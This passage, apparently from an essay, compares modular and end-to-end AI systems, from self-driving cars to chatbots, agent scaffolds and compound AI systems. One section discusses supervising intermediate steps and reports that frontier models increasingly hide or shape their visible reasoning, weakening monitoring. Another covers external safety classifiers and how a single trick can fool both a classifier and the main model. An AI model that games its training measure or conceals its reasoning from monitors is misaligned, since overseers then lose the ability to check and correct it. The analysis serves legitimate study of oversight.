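and engineers can measure the two factors separately in ordinary traffic. If each is one in 10,000, the product is one in 100 million. The saving comes entirely from the assumption about the detector, which is plausible because nearby cars look bigger. It could still fail for something like an overturned lorry, which is rare and most likely to be dangerous exactly where it blocks the lane.

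### Replacing one part at a time

Software engineers had reasons to divide programs into parts long before they trained neural networks. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) recommended modules because they make a system more flexible, easier to understand and quicker to develop. The economists Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark later described this flexibility as a set of options, since designers can replace each module separately and keep only the replacements that work.

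Suppose a system has two parts, and a redesign of either part is equally likely to make the system one point better or one point worse. If engineers can accept or reject each redesign separately, they gain one point on average. If they have to accept or reject both together, they gain only half a point, because a bad redesign often cancels out a good one.

This calculation assumes that the parts don't affect each other, but learned parts usually do. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, call this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a detector always reports distances 10% too long, a planner trained on its output will learn to allow for the error. If someone then corrects the detector, the planner will brake too early. Sculley and colleagues also warn that when a system combines the outputs of several models, improving one can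 make the whole system worse if its remaining mistakes coincide more often with those of the others.

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes a real system that wrote captions for photographs. One model listed the objects in the picture, another wrote 500 possible sentences, and a third picked the best. For one photograph, the system produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", though there was no computer. When researchers replaced the list of objects with a perfect one, the caption got worse, describing a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The corrected list did not include a person. The second model had probably added one because people wear glasses more often than teddy bears do.

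Kästner and colleagues trace such problems to the lack of specifications. In tax software, each part's output is either right or wrong for the input it received, so fixing one part can't make a correct system incorrect. But nobody can specify the correct caption for every list of objects a caption writer might receive, and this kind of difficulty is often why people use machine learning. This makes it hard to tell which part caused a bad caption, or which one to improve first.

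Entanglement between modules weakens the engineering case for them, but it doesn't clearly favour a single network. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) points out that everything inside an end-to-end model is entangled too, because training adjusts it all together. It gives the example of a company assistant whose rules for approving requests change. If the rules exist only in the model's weights, the company may have to retrain the model and test everything again. If a separate check applies the rules to each request, the company can edit the check and test only the cases it affects. This is a proposal rather than an experimental result, but most developers would recognise the problem.

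How much entanglement matters also depends on the interface. Billa's switch to a much smaller speech transcriber barely lowered accuracy, although nobody retrained the language model that read the transcripts. Language models are trained on so much imperfect text that they can handle text from a new source. A planner trained on one detector's output adapts much less well to a new detector. Being able to replace parts is therefore a stronger reason to keep text interfaces and tools than to keep several small networks that pass each other numbers.

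Interfaces also add work. Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system may be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data into and out of general-purpose packages. Evidence from open-source projects suggests that few systems contain many models. *Towards ML-Integration and Training Patterns for AI-Enabled Systems* (Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues, 2025) examined 359 applications. Those with trained models in their repositories had a median of two models and an average of five. The paper's best-known example of a larger system is Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, which it lists with 28 models. Kästner and colleagues give 18 for Apollo; even specialists can differ this much without a fixed rule for counting models.

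### Being able to check the steps

Dividing a system into parts also lets people check its intermediate steps. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by the non-profit research lab Ought, argues for systems made of steps that people understand and supervise directly. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, such a system might search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. A supervisor can judge each step without knowing the right final answer. That matters most for tasks such as forecasts over several decades, where the outcome comes too late to train on. The essay also argues that this approach is safer, because a system trained to score well on some measure may raise the score without doing what people wanted, and this is harder if each step has to make sense by itself.

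The essay concedes that there is strong pressure towards end-to-end training. Once builders have a working set of steps and a measure of the final result, they can almost always score better on that measure by training the steps together, and the steps then lose their separate meanings. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi. One of its three networks looks like a model of the game, but because the developers trained all three together, it need not represent anything a person would recognise.

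Ought suggested that a system could protect its own structure by having one component review proposed changes and reject those that blurred the components' roles. Ivan Vendrov replied that the people running the system would have little reason to add such a rule, since they could get better results without it. This objection is hard to answer because those who drop the rule get the benefit, while much of the harm from lost oversight may fall on other people. Ought mentions that laws might change these incentives, which seems more promising than relying on systems to protect their own structure.

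Vendrov thought modular systems were more likely to win because their parts can be reused. The builders of a robot arm could train one network to turn camera images into motor forces, or join a general vision network to a general action network using a shared way of describing objects. The modular arm is likely to be cheaper if many products share the cost of training the two networks and training costs more than running them. Sharing training costs also favoured general models in the previous section. It would favour a single network here too if one network learned to handle both vision and action for many robots.

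According to another reply to Ought, systems with many steps may not be easier to understand. Someone who knows what outcome a network was trained for, and in what environment, may be able to predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of code. That may be true of average behaviour, but this knowledge is less helpful for finding out why one particular decision went wrong.

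Models that reason in words before they answer seemed to let developers train a single network on outcomes and still read the steps it wrote. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that reading these steps is becoming a less reliable way to monitor models. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

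This makes designed interfaces more valuable, since a message between two parts leaves a record that people can read and software can check. But the record covers only those messages. If one part can solve most of a problem internally before it writes anything, splitting the system will restore only some of the lost oversight. Smaller parts that can't solve the whole problem would give people more to inspect, though they would usually make the system less capable.

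### Self-driving cars as a test

Driving is a good test because companies have built both modular and end-to-end systems for cars, and failures can do serious harm. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes the usual modular design as five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The perception stage might pass on only a box around each object and a label, leaving out details of the scene that the planner could have used. The end-to-end approach goes back to ALVINN, a 1989 system that turned a camera image of 30 by 32 points and readings from a laser range finder directly into steering directions.

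ALVINN could learn from so little data because a recording of a human driver shows the right steering at every moment. Unlike the search through 10,000 combinations, imitating a driver provides frequent feedback, and it needs no labels for cars or lanes. The feedback is much poorer for rare events, such as a child running into the road, because few recordings contain them.

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, a research system that lies between the two designs. It has separate modules for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting movement, predicting which areas will be occupied, and planning a path. The modules pass each other learned lists of numbers, and the researchers trained them together while also scoring their intermediate outputs. They trained the tracking and mapping modules first, then the whole system, because this was more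 stable. That fits Glasmachers' advice to begin with the simpler modules, but the finished system is one network under the counting rules. It has one designed interface, where a separate calculation uses the map of occupied areas to move the planned path away from likely collisions.

The main companies have also described different designs:

| Company | Stated design | What remains separate |
|---|---|---|
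| Waymo | Parts that train together and exchange learned representations, but also output explicit objects and road features (December 2025) | A layer that checks planned paths |
| Mobileye | A "compound AI system" (2024) | A camera subsystem, and another that uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers |
| Tesla | One end-to-end network for city streets, in place of more than 300,000 lines of code (2024) | No separate planner in the stated design |
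| Wayve | An end-to-end driving model | No separate perception and planning modules in the stated design |

None of these descriptions lists every network in the car, so they give only minimum counts. They show that joint training has spread well beyond the companies that call their systems end-to-end. In 2025, Waymo had the longest public record of driving without a person at the wheel, with more than 100 million miles. It trained its parts together but kept explicit outputs and a separate check. This record is some evidence for the mixed design, though Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in their sensors, maps and choice of cities.

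Checks and backups are probably the best reason for a car to keep separate parts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give an example with three parts that each fail about once in a million inputs, where an accident requires all three to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of this is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A factor *c* allows for slight dependence between the parts by limiting how much more likely one part is to fail when the others have failed. With *c* = 1.1, the bound becomes 1.1³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, about 16 million inputs without a failure in any part are enough to show with 95% confidence that each part's failure rate is below one in a million, while testing the whole system directly would take around 10¹⁸ inputs.

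These parts work in parallel, as backups for one another. If three such parts were arranged in a pipeline, where any one failure spoils the result, the pipeline would fail about three times in a million. Dividing a system therefore makes it safer only if the parts can cover for each other.

The calculation is also extremely sensitive to shared causes. Fog, a dirty windscreen or an unfamiliar kind of vehicle might defeat all three parts at once. If each part still fails once in a million inputs, but some of those failures hit all three together, the result is roughly:

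| Share of each part's failures that hit all three | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁷ |
| All | 10⁻⁶ |

If even one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause, the risk is a billion times higher than if the parts failed independently. To test whether a second part fails more often when the first has failed, engineers need a baseline for comparison. If the parts are independent, they can expect only one joint failure in about a million failures of the first part. At one failure per million inputs, that takes about 10¹² inputs. Most of the saving therefore depends on a judgement about what could make the parts fail together, which short tests can't confirm.

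Different sensors make that judgement easier to defend, since darkness affects a camera much more than it affects radar. The judgement would be much harder to defend for three networks that use the same cameras and learned from the same recordings, however different their designs. The calculation also doesn't require each backup to be divided into modules. A car could have one end-to-end network that drives from cameras and another that drives from radar and lidar, with a simple rule that follows the lower of the two suggested speeds. The car would have two designed interfaces, but neither network would need separate modules for perception and planning.

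## Have chatbots become single models?

Chatbots are easier to compare than cars, because people can talk to both a modular system and a single network and rate their replies. Since about 2014, most of the parts that once worked out a chatbot's reply have merged into one language model. Other parts remain outside that model, and OpenAI added new ones to ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026.

### One message on its way through XiaoIce

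Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in May 2014. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) traces a conversation in which XiaoIce named the pop singer Ashin as its idol and the user replied, "You like Ashin that much, huh?"

A dialogue manager, the system's central controller, stored the message along with the rest of the session. An "empathetic computing" module then rewrote it so that it would make sense by itself. This message needed no change, but in the next one the module replaced "him" with "Ashin". A set of classifiers labelled the topic, the user's intent, mood and opinion, and the module added details from the user's profile, which described a 25-year-old salesman who liked singing. Hand-written rules then produced a matching description of the reply: it should stay on the topic, sound happy and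 suit XiaoIce's persona, an 18-year-old girl. The output was a list of four items,

s = (Q_c, C, e_Q, e_R),

where Q_c is the rewritten message, C is the conversation so far, e_Q describes the user and e_R describes the intended reply.

The dialogue manager used this list to choose which component would answer. Most text messages went to Core Chat, which collected up to 400 candidate replies from a database of past exchanges, up to 20 from a neural network that wrote them word by word, and up to 400 from a database of sentences from lectures and news articles. A ranking program scored the candidates on how well they fitted the message, the conversation and the intended tone, then picked at random from those above a set score. XiaoIce answered by asking why not, and whether the user disliked Ashin.

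Four turns later, XiaoIce offered to send a song and the user wrote only "Okay". The rewriting step turned this into "Okay, send The Time Machine", and a song-playing skill took over. XiaoIce had 230 skills, most of which followed hand-written rules.

Microsoft had good reasons not to use the neural network alone. Zhou and colleagues had judges rate replies from 0 (likely to end the conversation) to 2 (likely to keep it going). The network alone averaged 0.40, the database of past exchanges 0.87, and the two together 1.09. Two-thirds of the network's replies got the lowest rating. The network also had no access to current facts, so it would answer a question about tomorrow's weather with a plausible guess.

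Microsoft mainly measured XiaoIce's success by the average number of conversation turns per session, which rose from 5 for the first version to 23. Conversations between people averaged 9 in Microsoft's study. XiaoIce had already reached 23 in August 2016, a year before it gained the neural network, so the network can't have caused the rise. The measure is also doubtful, since a chatbot that misunderstands a request may need more turns to deal with it. Zhou and colleagues tried to limit this problem by averaging over months, reasoning that users would stop coming back to an annoying chatbot.

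Modular designs did well in competition too. Amazon's Alexa Prize asked university teams to build chatbots that could hold a spoken conversation. According to *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020), most of the 2017 and 2018 entries had the same six blocks: speech recognition, language understanding, dialogue management, a knowledge base, reply writing and speech synthesis.

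*Gunrock* (Yu, Cohn and colleagues, 2019) describes the chatbot of that name, which won in 2018. When the speech recogniser produced "stars born is good", Gunrock compared the sound of the phrase with a list of popular film titles and found *A Star Is Born*. Other components split long messages into sentences and labelled each with one of 23 types of conversational act. A dialogue manager then picked one of 11 topic modules, such as films or animals, and the reply came from hand-written templates. Gunrock also had more than 1,000 prepared answers about its own tastes and history.

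Across 34,432 conversations in early 2019, users gave Gunrock an average rating of 3.65 out of 5. The average conversation had about 21 turns, but the median was 13, because a few very long conversations raised the average. XiaoIce's figure of 23 turns is also an average, and one user's session lasted 7,151 turns. A typical XiaoIce session was therefore probably much shorter than 23 turns.

### Meena replaces the parts with one network

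In 2020, Google researchers asked whether a chatbot needed all these components or just a bigger network (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*). They trained Meena, a network with 2.6 billion weights, on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Meena learned to predict the next reply from up to seven earlier turns, one piece of a word at a time. The researchers didn't give it a list of topics, a mood classifier or a set of templates.

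To compare Meena with other chatbots, the researchers had people judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know" may make sense, but it isn't specific. The score is the average of the two percentages:

| Chatbot | Design | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 86% |
| Meena, full version | One network with added filters | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | One network | 72% |
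| Mitsuku | Modular | 56% |
| Cleverbot | Modular | 56% |
| DialoGPT | One network | 48% |
| XiaoIce | Modular | 31% |

XiaoIce's score is probably too low. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge that their testers couldn't reset its memory between conversations, that most of them shared one account, and that they may have used a limited version of it. The measure also leaves out empathy, which was XiaoIce's main purpose. A trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 35% in a similar test, though few people would prefer it as a companion. Each system did well on the measure its own developers chose, and nobody measured how long users would keep talking to Meena over several months.

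Mitsuku and Cleverbot are fairer comparisons, and Meena scored far higher than both. But DialoGPT, also a single network, scored lower than Mitsuku and Cleverbot, though Google had to write some of the software that chose its replies. DialoGPT had 762 million weights, less than a third as many as Meena. Among versions of Meena, how well the network predicted text accounted for 93% of the variation in score. The results suggest that a single network beats a modular system on a given task above some crossover point in data, computing power and model capacity. For casual conversation, DialoGPT seems to have been below this point and Meena above it.

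Even so, the best version of Meena combined the network with other components. The program around the network drew 20 candidate replies and kept the one to which the network assigned the highest probability, which added about 10 points to the score over drawing a single reply. A better way of drawing candidates raised the score from 72% to 74%. The basic version began to repeat itself in about a third of conversations, and a hand-written rule that removed repetitive candidates raised the score to 79%. The full version also had a separate classifier that blocked offensive replies.

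### Search, memory and safety filters

A network trained only on old conversations can't look anything up. *LaMDA* (2022) describes how Google dealt with this in a 137-billion-weight successor to Meena. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA's draft reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Miró. This was almost certainly false, since Miró was active from 1918 and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the 1970s. LaMDA then wrote search queries about the two artists, found no support for the claim, and replaced it with a fact from a museum's website about her work in Japanese flower arrangement.

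The same network wrote the draft, the queries and the final reply. Ordinary software read the first word of each output to determine whether to send the rest to the user or to a set of tools, which contained a search system, a calculator and a translator. LaMDA also rated its own candidate replies. The software discarded any that LaMDA rated as too unsafe, then ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting),

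where each P is the network's estimate that a human judge would apply that label. XiaoIce had used a separate ranking program for this job. LaMDA thus reduced the number of networks by more than the number of interfaces, because designers still specified what passed between the steps.

With tools and further training, LaMDA had support from a known source for 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world. It's hard to say how much the tools contributed, because LaMDA also learned from thousands of replies that people had checked and corrected. The evidence for search is clearer in BlenderBot 2, an earlier chatbot from Meta. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022) reports that the chatbot's search module cut its rate of made-up knowledge from 9.1% to 3.0%.

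*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divided the work still further. The chatbot had nine modules, with jobs such as deciding whether to search, writing the query, picking out useful text from the results, saving a fact about the user and writing the reply. If a user mentioned having a black cat, one module could save "I have a black cat" for later conversations. An outside search engine ran the searches, but a single language model did the other eight jobs, and a code in its input indicated which one to do. In a diagram, BlenderBot 3 looks much like an older modular chatbot, but nearly all its modules share the same weights.

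This division helped with training. The researchers tested different kinds of feedback on SeeKeR, their group's earlier chatbot, which also searched the web. People rated 49.3% of its replies as good at first, 52.2% after training on corrected final replies, and 56.7% after training on corrections to particular modules, such as a better search query. As with the reasoning tasks in the previous section, feedback on each step helped without requiring a separate network for each step.

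Safety was the exception. Meta had trained BlenderBot 2 itself to avoid unsafe replies, but gave BlenderBot 3 a separate safety classifier because in its tests this was safer and just as engaging. The classifier and a keyword list checked both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. If either flagged something, the chatbot changed the subject.

### What ChatGPT put into one set of weights

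OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To build it, OpenAI took a language model that had learned to predict text and trained it on conversations in which people played both the user and the assistant. People also ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict their rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. The reward model runs only during training, so it doesn't add to the chatbot's network count.

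After this training, a single model could do most of the jobs that XiaoIce's designers had given to separate components. It could work out what "him" referred to, follow a change of topic, write a poem, comfort someone and keep a consistent tone. It could also ask for missing details and refuse some requests. Developers no longer needed to build a new skill for every kind of request. However, the model's weights still couldn't supply new information such as tomorrow's weather forecast, and OpenAI used a separate moderation model to warn about or block some unsafe content.

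ChatGPT therefore settled part of the disagreement about modular chatbots. Using separate parts to understand a message and compose a reply became obsolete once a large network could do both. Developers still had reasons to add search or an independent safety check, and voice and speed then gave OpenAI new reasons to divide the work.

### Voice went from three models to one, then to two

According to OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT‑4o, ChatGPT's original voice mode, a chain of three models, took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT‑3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT‑4. The single network that replaced it took 0.32 seconds on average and as little as 0.23.

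Some of that gain may have come from a faster language model rather than from removing the hand-offs, since switching from GPT‑3.5 to GPT‑4 had added 2.6 seconds to the older chain. A chain of faster models would have been a better comparison. Still, each stage in a simple chain has to wait for at least some output from the previous one, and the single network avoids this.

The single model had to wait for the user to finish speaking, and OpenAI acknowledges that a short pause or background noise could make it interrupt. GPT‑Live, which replaced it as the default in July 2026, listens and speaks at the same time. It chooses many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or use a tool. It can keep talking while a second model, initially GPT‑5.5, works on a harder question.

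GPT‑Live is therefore less of a single model than the system it replaced, but it divides the work differently from the old pipeline, which separated listening, thinking and speaking. GPT‑Live combines listening and speaking in one network and handles slow thinking separately. A conversation partner has to react within a fraction of a second, while a good answer to a hard question may take a minute.

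OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred GPT‑Live to the earlier single model in conversations of 5 to 10 minutes. GPT‑Live also did substantially better on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, and made strong gains on a test of web research. But in these tests it could pass questions to GPT‑5.5, so much of the improvement in reasoning may have come from that model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) supports this interpretation, since it rates the voice models as less capable than GPT‑5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. The comparison would be more informative if OpenAI had also tested GPT‑Live without GPT‑5.5.

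It is also unclear whether GPT‑Live responds faster than GPT‑4o did. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* lists delay measurements among the details that OpenAI hadn't disclosed at launch. A useful measurement would time both the first spoken reaction and the finished answer, because a system can say "let me check" before it has an answer.

Neither design is more reliable in every setting. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* criticises chains of separate speech models for their delays and "brittle handoffs". Direct audio helped in Mangla's phone-call tests, but the stronger pipeline in Billa's experiments coped better with background noise. A customer service line with many noisy calls and simple requests might do better with a pipeline, while a companion or a language tutor would benefit more from hearing the user's tone.

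Separating the thinking also lets OpenAI replace the background model without retraining the voice model. Developers can connect GPT‑Live to GPT‑6 Astra, a stronger model, or to one from another company. The old pipeline had the same advantage. In July 2026, OpenAI demonstrated it with GPT‑5.5 Instant, a language model much newer than the pipeline.

### The router that OpenAI planned to remove

In August 2025, OpenAI divided ChatGPT's text service too. The *GPT-5 System Card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on how complex the conversation was, whether it needed tools, and whether the user had written something like "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on data such as when users switched models by hand. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of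 the two models took over. The service therefore had at least five networks and four interfaces.

In the card, OpenAI also announced a plan to combine these abilities in a single model "in the near future". But first it took the router away from most users. In a release note of 11 December 2025, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, OpenAI said it was ending automatic switching to reasoning models for people on the free and cheapest paid plans. They would now get GPT‑5.2 Instant unless they chose a reasoning model. Subscribers on the more expensive plans kept the router.

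Slow answers and cost probably both contributed to the change. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had reduced the number of daily users, apparently because they disliked waiting. Gizmodo's headline attributes the change to cost. If a reasoning answer costs ten times as much as a quick one, raising the share of reasoning answers from 1% to 7% would increase the average cost per answer by about 50%. Neither explanation implies that the router chose badly, because the questions it sent to reasoning models may still have been the right ones.

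The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught people that slower answers are often better. That might help with difficult questions, but many people ask ChatGPT simple ones and reasonably want a fast reply. A router is useful because most users don't know in advance which questions need more thought.

OpenAI took longer to merge its models than "the near future" suggests. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from the same day as the release note, still lists GPT‑5.2 Instant and GPT‑5.2 Thinking under separate names. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that another Instant model, GPT‑5.5 Instant, became the default in May 2026. OpenAI did not use one model for most of the range of thinking levels until GPT‑6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT‑6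 Sol handles every level from Instant to Extra High, which users choose with a slider. On the free plan, a smaller model, GPT‑5.6 Luna, provides both quick answers and longer thinking.

So OpenAI largely carried out its plan, assuming that each model name refers to a single network. But users now do part of the router's job, because they have to judge how hard a question is. Some automatic switching remains. Business customers can let ChatGPT add more thinking to questions asked at the Instant level, and subscribers who reach a limit may get a different model. The most demanding setting, Pro, runs on GPT‑6 Astra instead of GPT‑6 Sol. One network can now handle questions across a wide range of difficulty, but cost still gives OpenAI a reason to keep several.

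### Safety checks outside the model

Safety checks seem the least likely of the separate parts to disappear. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but also checks conversations from outside the model. For GPT‑Live, the system monitors what the user says and what the model generates, and can interrupt a reply, play a safety message or end the call. OpenAI says GPT‑5.6 also combines protections trained into the model with real-time checks around it.

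The arrangement for pictures is more detailed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes text classifiers that can block a request before image generation begins, image classifiers that check any pictures the user supplies, and a final check of the generated picture. The final check can catch a harmful picture even if the request looked harmless. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate model card for a classifier that deals with images of child sexual abuse.

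Safety can affect routing too. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an independent critique, cites a post of 2 September 2025 in which OpenAI acknowledged a new routing system for users in acute distress. Its main objection is the lack of disclosure. Undisclosed routing also makes modules harder to count, because a user can't tell from the reply how many models were involved.

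A separate classifier adds much less protection if the same trick fools both it and the main model. OpenAI also used classifiers to filter GPT‑5's training data, but those aren't included in the counts.

The largest gap in the record is the number of safety classifiers. OpenAI's descriptions show that checks exist, but often not how many networks perform them. For GPT‑6.2, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, both totals are unknown. A single product name is weak evidence of a single network, since the name GPT‑5 covered more than one.

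### The counts from 2018 to 2026

Most of the figures below are minimums. The figures for XiaoIce include its reply generator, two kinds of text-matching network, three image networks, a poem-writing network and one interface for each skill. A batch of candidate replies from one model counts as a single hand-off. BlenderBot 3's nine modules need at least eight connections, and its safety classifier and keyword list add two more.

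| System | Date | Network count | Interface count |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce, sixth version | July 2018 | At least 7 | More than 230 |
| Gunrock | Early 2019 | Unknown | At least 15 |
| Meena, full version | January 2020 | 1, or 2 if the safety classifier is a network | 2 |
| LaMDA | January 2022 | At least 1 | At least 4 |
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022 | 2 | At least 10 |
| ChatGPT, text | November 2022 | At least 2 | At least 1 |
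| ChatGPT voice, original chain | 2023 | At least 3 | At least 2 |
| ChatGPT voice with GPT‑4o | 2024 | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| ChatGPT with the GPT‑5 router | August 2025 | At least 5 | At least 4 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 2026 | At least 3, if the classifiers are networks | At least 3 |
| ChatGPT voice with GPT‑Live | July 2026 | At least 2 | At least 2 |
| ChatGPT with GPT‑6 Sol, including a fallback model | 2026 | At least 2 | At least 2 |
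| GPT‑6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 | Late 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |

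## Do tools, scaffolds and teams of agents make AI systems modular again?

The language models behind chatbots also do longer jobs, such as fixing a bug or researching a market, by working in a loop with ordinary software. Each pass through the loop crosses an interface that people designed, and a large job may involve dozens of runs of the model. The number of interfaces has therefore gone up a lot, but the number of neural networks has hardly changed, because most of the new parts are ordinary programs or more runs of the same model.

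### How an agent loop works

Suppose someone asks an agent for the date of a company's next annual meeting. The scaffold, the software around the model, puts the question, some instructions and a description of each tool into the model's context, which is the text the model can read. The model then writes a search request in a format the designers specified. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model reads the longer context and writes either another request or an answer. If the results are two years old, it can search again with different words.

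In symbols, let *c*ₜ be the context at step *t*, *a*ₜ the model's output and *o*ₜ whatever the tool returns. Then

aₜ = model(cₜ), oₜ = tool(aₜ), cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + aₜ + oₜ,

where the plus signs mean adding text to the end. The loop stops when *a*ₜ is an answer and not a request. The weights stay the same throughout, so whatever the agent finds out during the job exists only in the context. Since a context has a maximum length, the scaffold for a long job also needs a rule for what to keep. It can cut the oldest text, or it can have the model write a summary, which developers call compaction.

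An agent that runs thirty searches through one search tool still counts as only 1 network and 1 interface.

A sub-agent can be another tool. The programmer Simon Willison found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, passed some research tasks to a sub-agent through a tool call (Willison 2025, *Anthropic*). The main run describes the task, and a second run works on it in its own context and sends back a report. This saves space in the main run's context, which receives a page of findings instead of the hundred pages the sub-agent read.

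Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a larger version. A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan to memory, because the scaffold cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then starts sub-agents, usually three to five at a time, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent decides whether to start more. When it has enough information, a separate citation agent matches the report's claims to their sources.

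In the version Anthropic tested, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the sub-agents on Claude Sonnet 4. That makes two networks, assuming the citation agent used one of the same models. With *k* sub-agents that each use one search tool, there are at least 2*k* + 2 interfaces: *k* between the lead agent and the sub-agents, *k* between the sub-agents and the search tool, one for the memory and one for the citation agent. Three sub-agents give 8 interfaces and ten give 22, with two networks in both cases.

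Many of the early failures happened at these hand-offs. When the lead agent told its sub-agents to research "the semiconductor shortage", one looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic's engineers responded by having the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and clear limits to its task. They also added rules to the prompt for how many sub-agents to use, because early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple question. So the model chose the structure of each run, but people had given it fairly detailed instructions on how to choose.

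### The case for compound AI systems

Zaharia and colleagues claimed in 2024 that the best results increasingly come from compound AI systems, in which several components work together on a task. Some research supports this. Lee and colleagues describe a language model that could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems when combined with a symbolic solver, a program that applies rules of logic exactly. They also describe models that matched human programmers when given search engines and code interpreters.

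In both examples, software does something that language models did unreliably at the time. This mainly supports giving a model tools, and is weaker evidence that several models are better than one.

Around the time of GPT‑4, Raghu, Schmidt and Zaharia predicted in *Does one large model rule them all?* that specialised systems with several AI models would do the most valuable work, while general models would handle the many less valuable tasks. They imagine a self-driving car company adopting a future general model with impressive driving skills. The company can't replace its whole system at once, so it adds the model as one component. Tests reveal gaps in quality, engineers fill them with specialised components, and these may eventually replace the general model altogether.

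The thought experiment stops too early, because another general model will arrive while the engineers are still filling gaps in the last one. Specialised parts will accumulate only if developers find gaps faster than new models close them. Raghu and colleagues also argue that companies with valuable private data will want to train their own models on it. That seems right for some companies, but they can train a single model on that data.

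Cost is a better reason to use several models. Gravara and colleagues found that a small, cheap model, Llama 3.2 3B, solved 78% of a sample of school mathematics problems, while the rest needed models that cost up to a hundred times more per question. In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, and the system passes a question to the expensive model only if the answer looks doubtful. If a cheap answer costs 1 unit, an expensive one costs 100 and the system always recognises a wrong answer, the average cost is

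1 + 0.22 × 100 = 23 units,

compared with 100 for using the expensive model every time. A real check makes mistakes, so the system loses some accuracy or some of the saving.

### Tuning a system that gradients can't cross

A compound system may contain many prompts, and rewording one can change what the others need to say. Lee and colleagues define the problem as choosing the system Φ with the highest average score on a set of *N* training questions:

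max over Φ of (1/N) Σ μ(Φ(qᵢ), mᵢ),

where *qᵢ* is a question, *mᵢ* is whatever the scorer needs to judge the answer, such as the correct one, and μ is the score. Because text and tool calls block gradients, a developer can see that the score fell but can't calculate how much each prompt contributed.

Developers can choose prompts by trial and error, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five components with ten candidate prompts each give 100,000 combinations, and each combination needs testing on many questions. The MIPRO method tests some combinations of instructions and worked examples, builds a statistical model of which ones tend to score well, and uses that model to choose what to test next.

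TextGrad uses written criticism in place of gradients. Suppose a research system wrongly gives last year's figure for a company's profits. One language model compares the answer with the correct one and describes the mistake. Another works backwards through the system and suggests what each component should have done, for instance that the query writer should have included the year. A third rewrites the prompts. Vague criticism can get worse as it passes back through the components, and the number of model calls grows with the number of components. Trace, a similar method, avoids much of this by giving a model a record of the run and having it rewrite all the prompts at once.

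Other methods also change the weights. BetterTogether alternates between improving the prompts and training the models, which worked better than doing either alone. Half of the 26 methods in Lee and colleagues' survey can also change the system's structure, much as neural architecture search changes a network's structure. AFlow, for example, represents the system as a Python program, so it can add a loop or a condition.

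Lee and colleagues note that the evidence for tuning with written feedback is mostly experimental, with little theory, and that the methods often rely on expensive commercial models. Tuned prompts may also need retuning when a new model comes out. These are disadvantages compared with gradient descent, but they matter less when the underlying model is good enough to work with a plain prompt.

### What teams of agents gain, and what they cost

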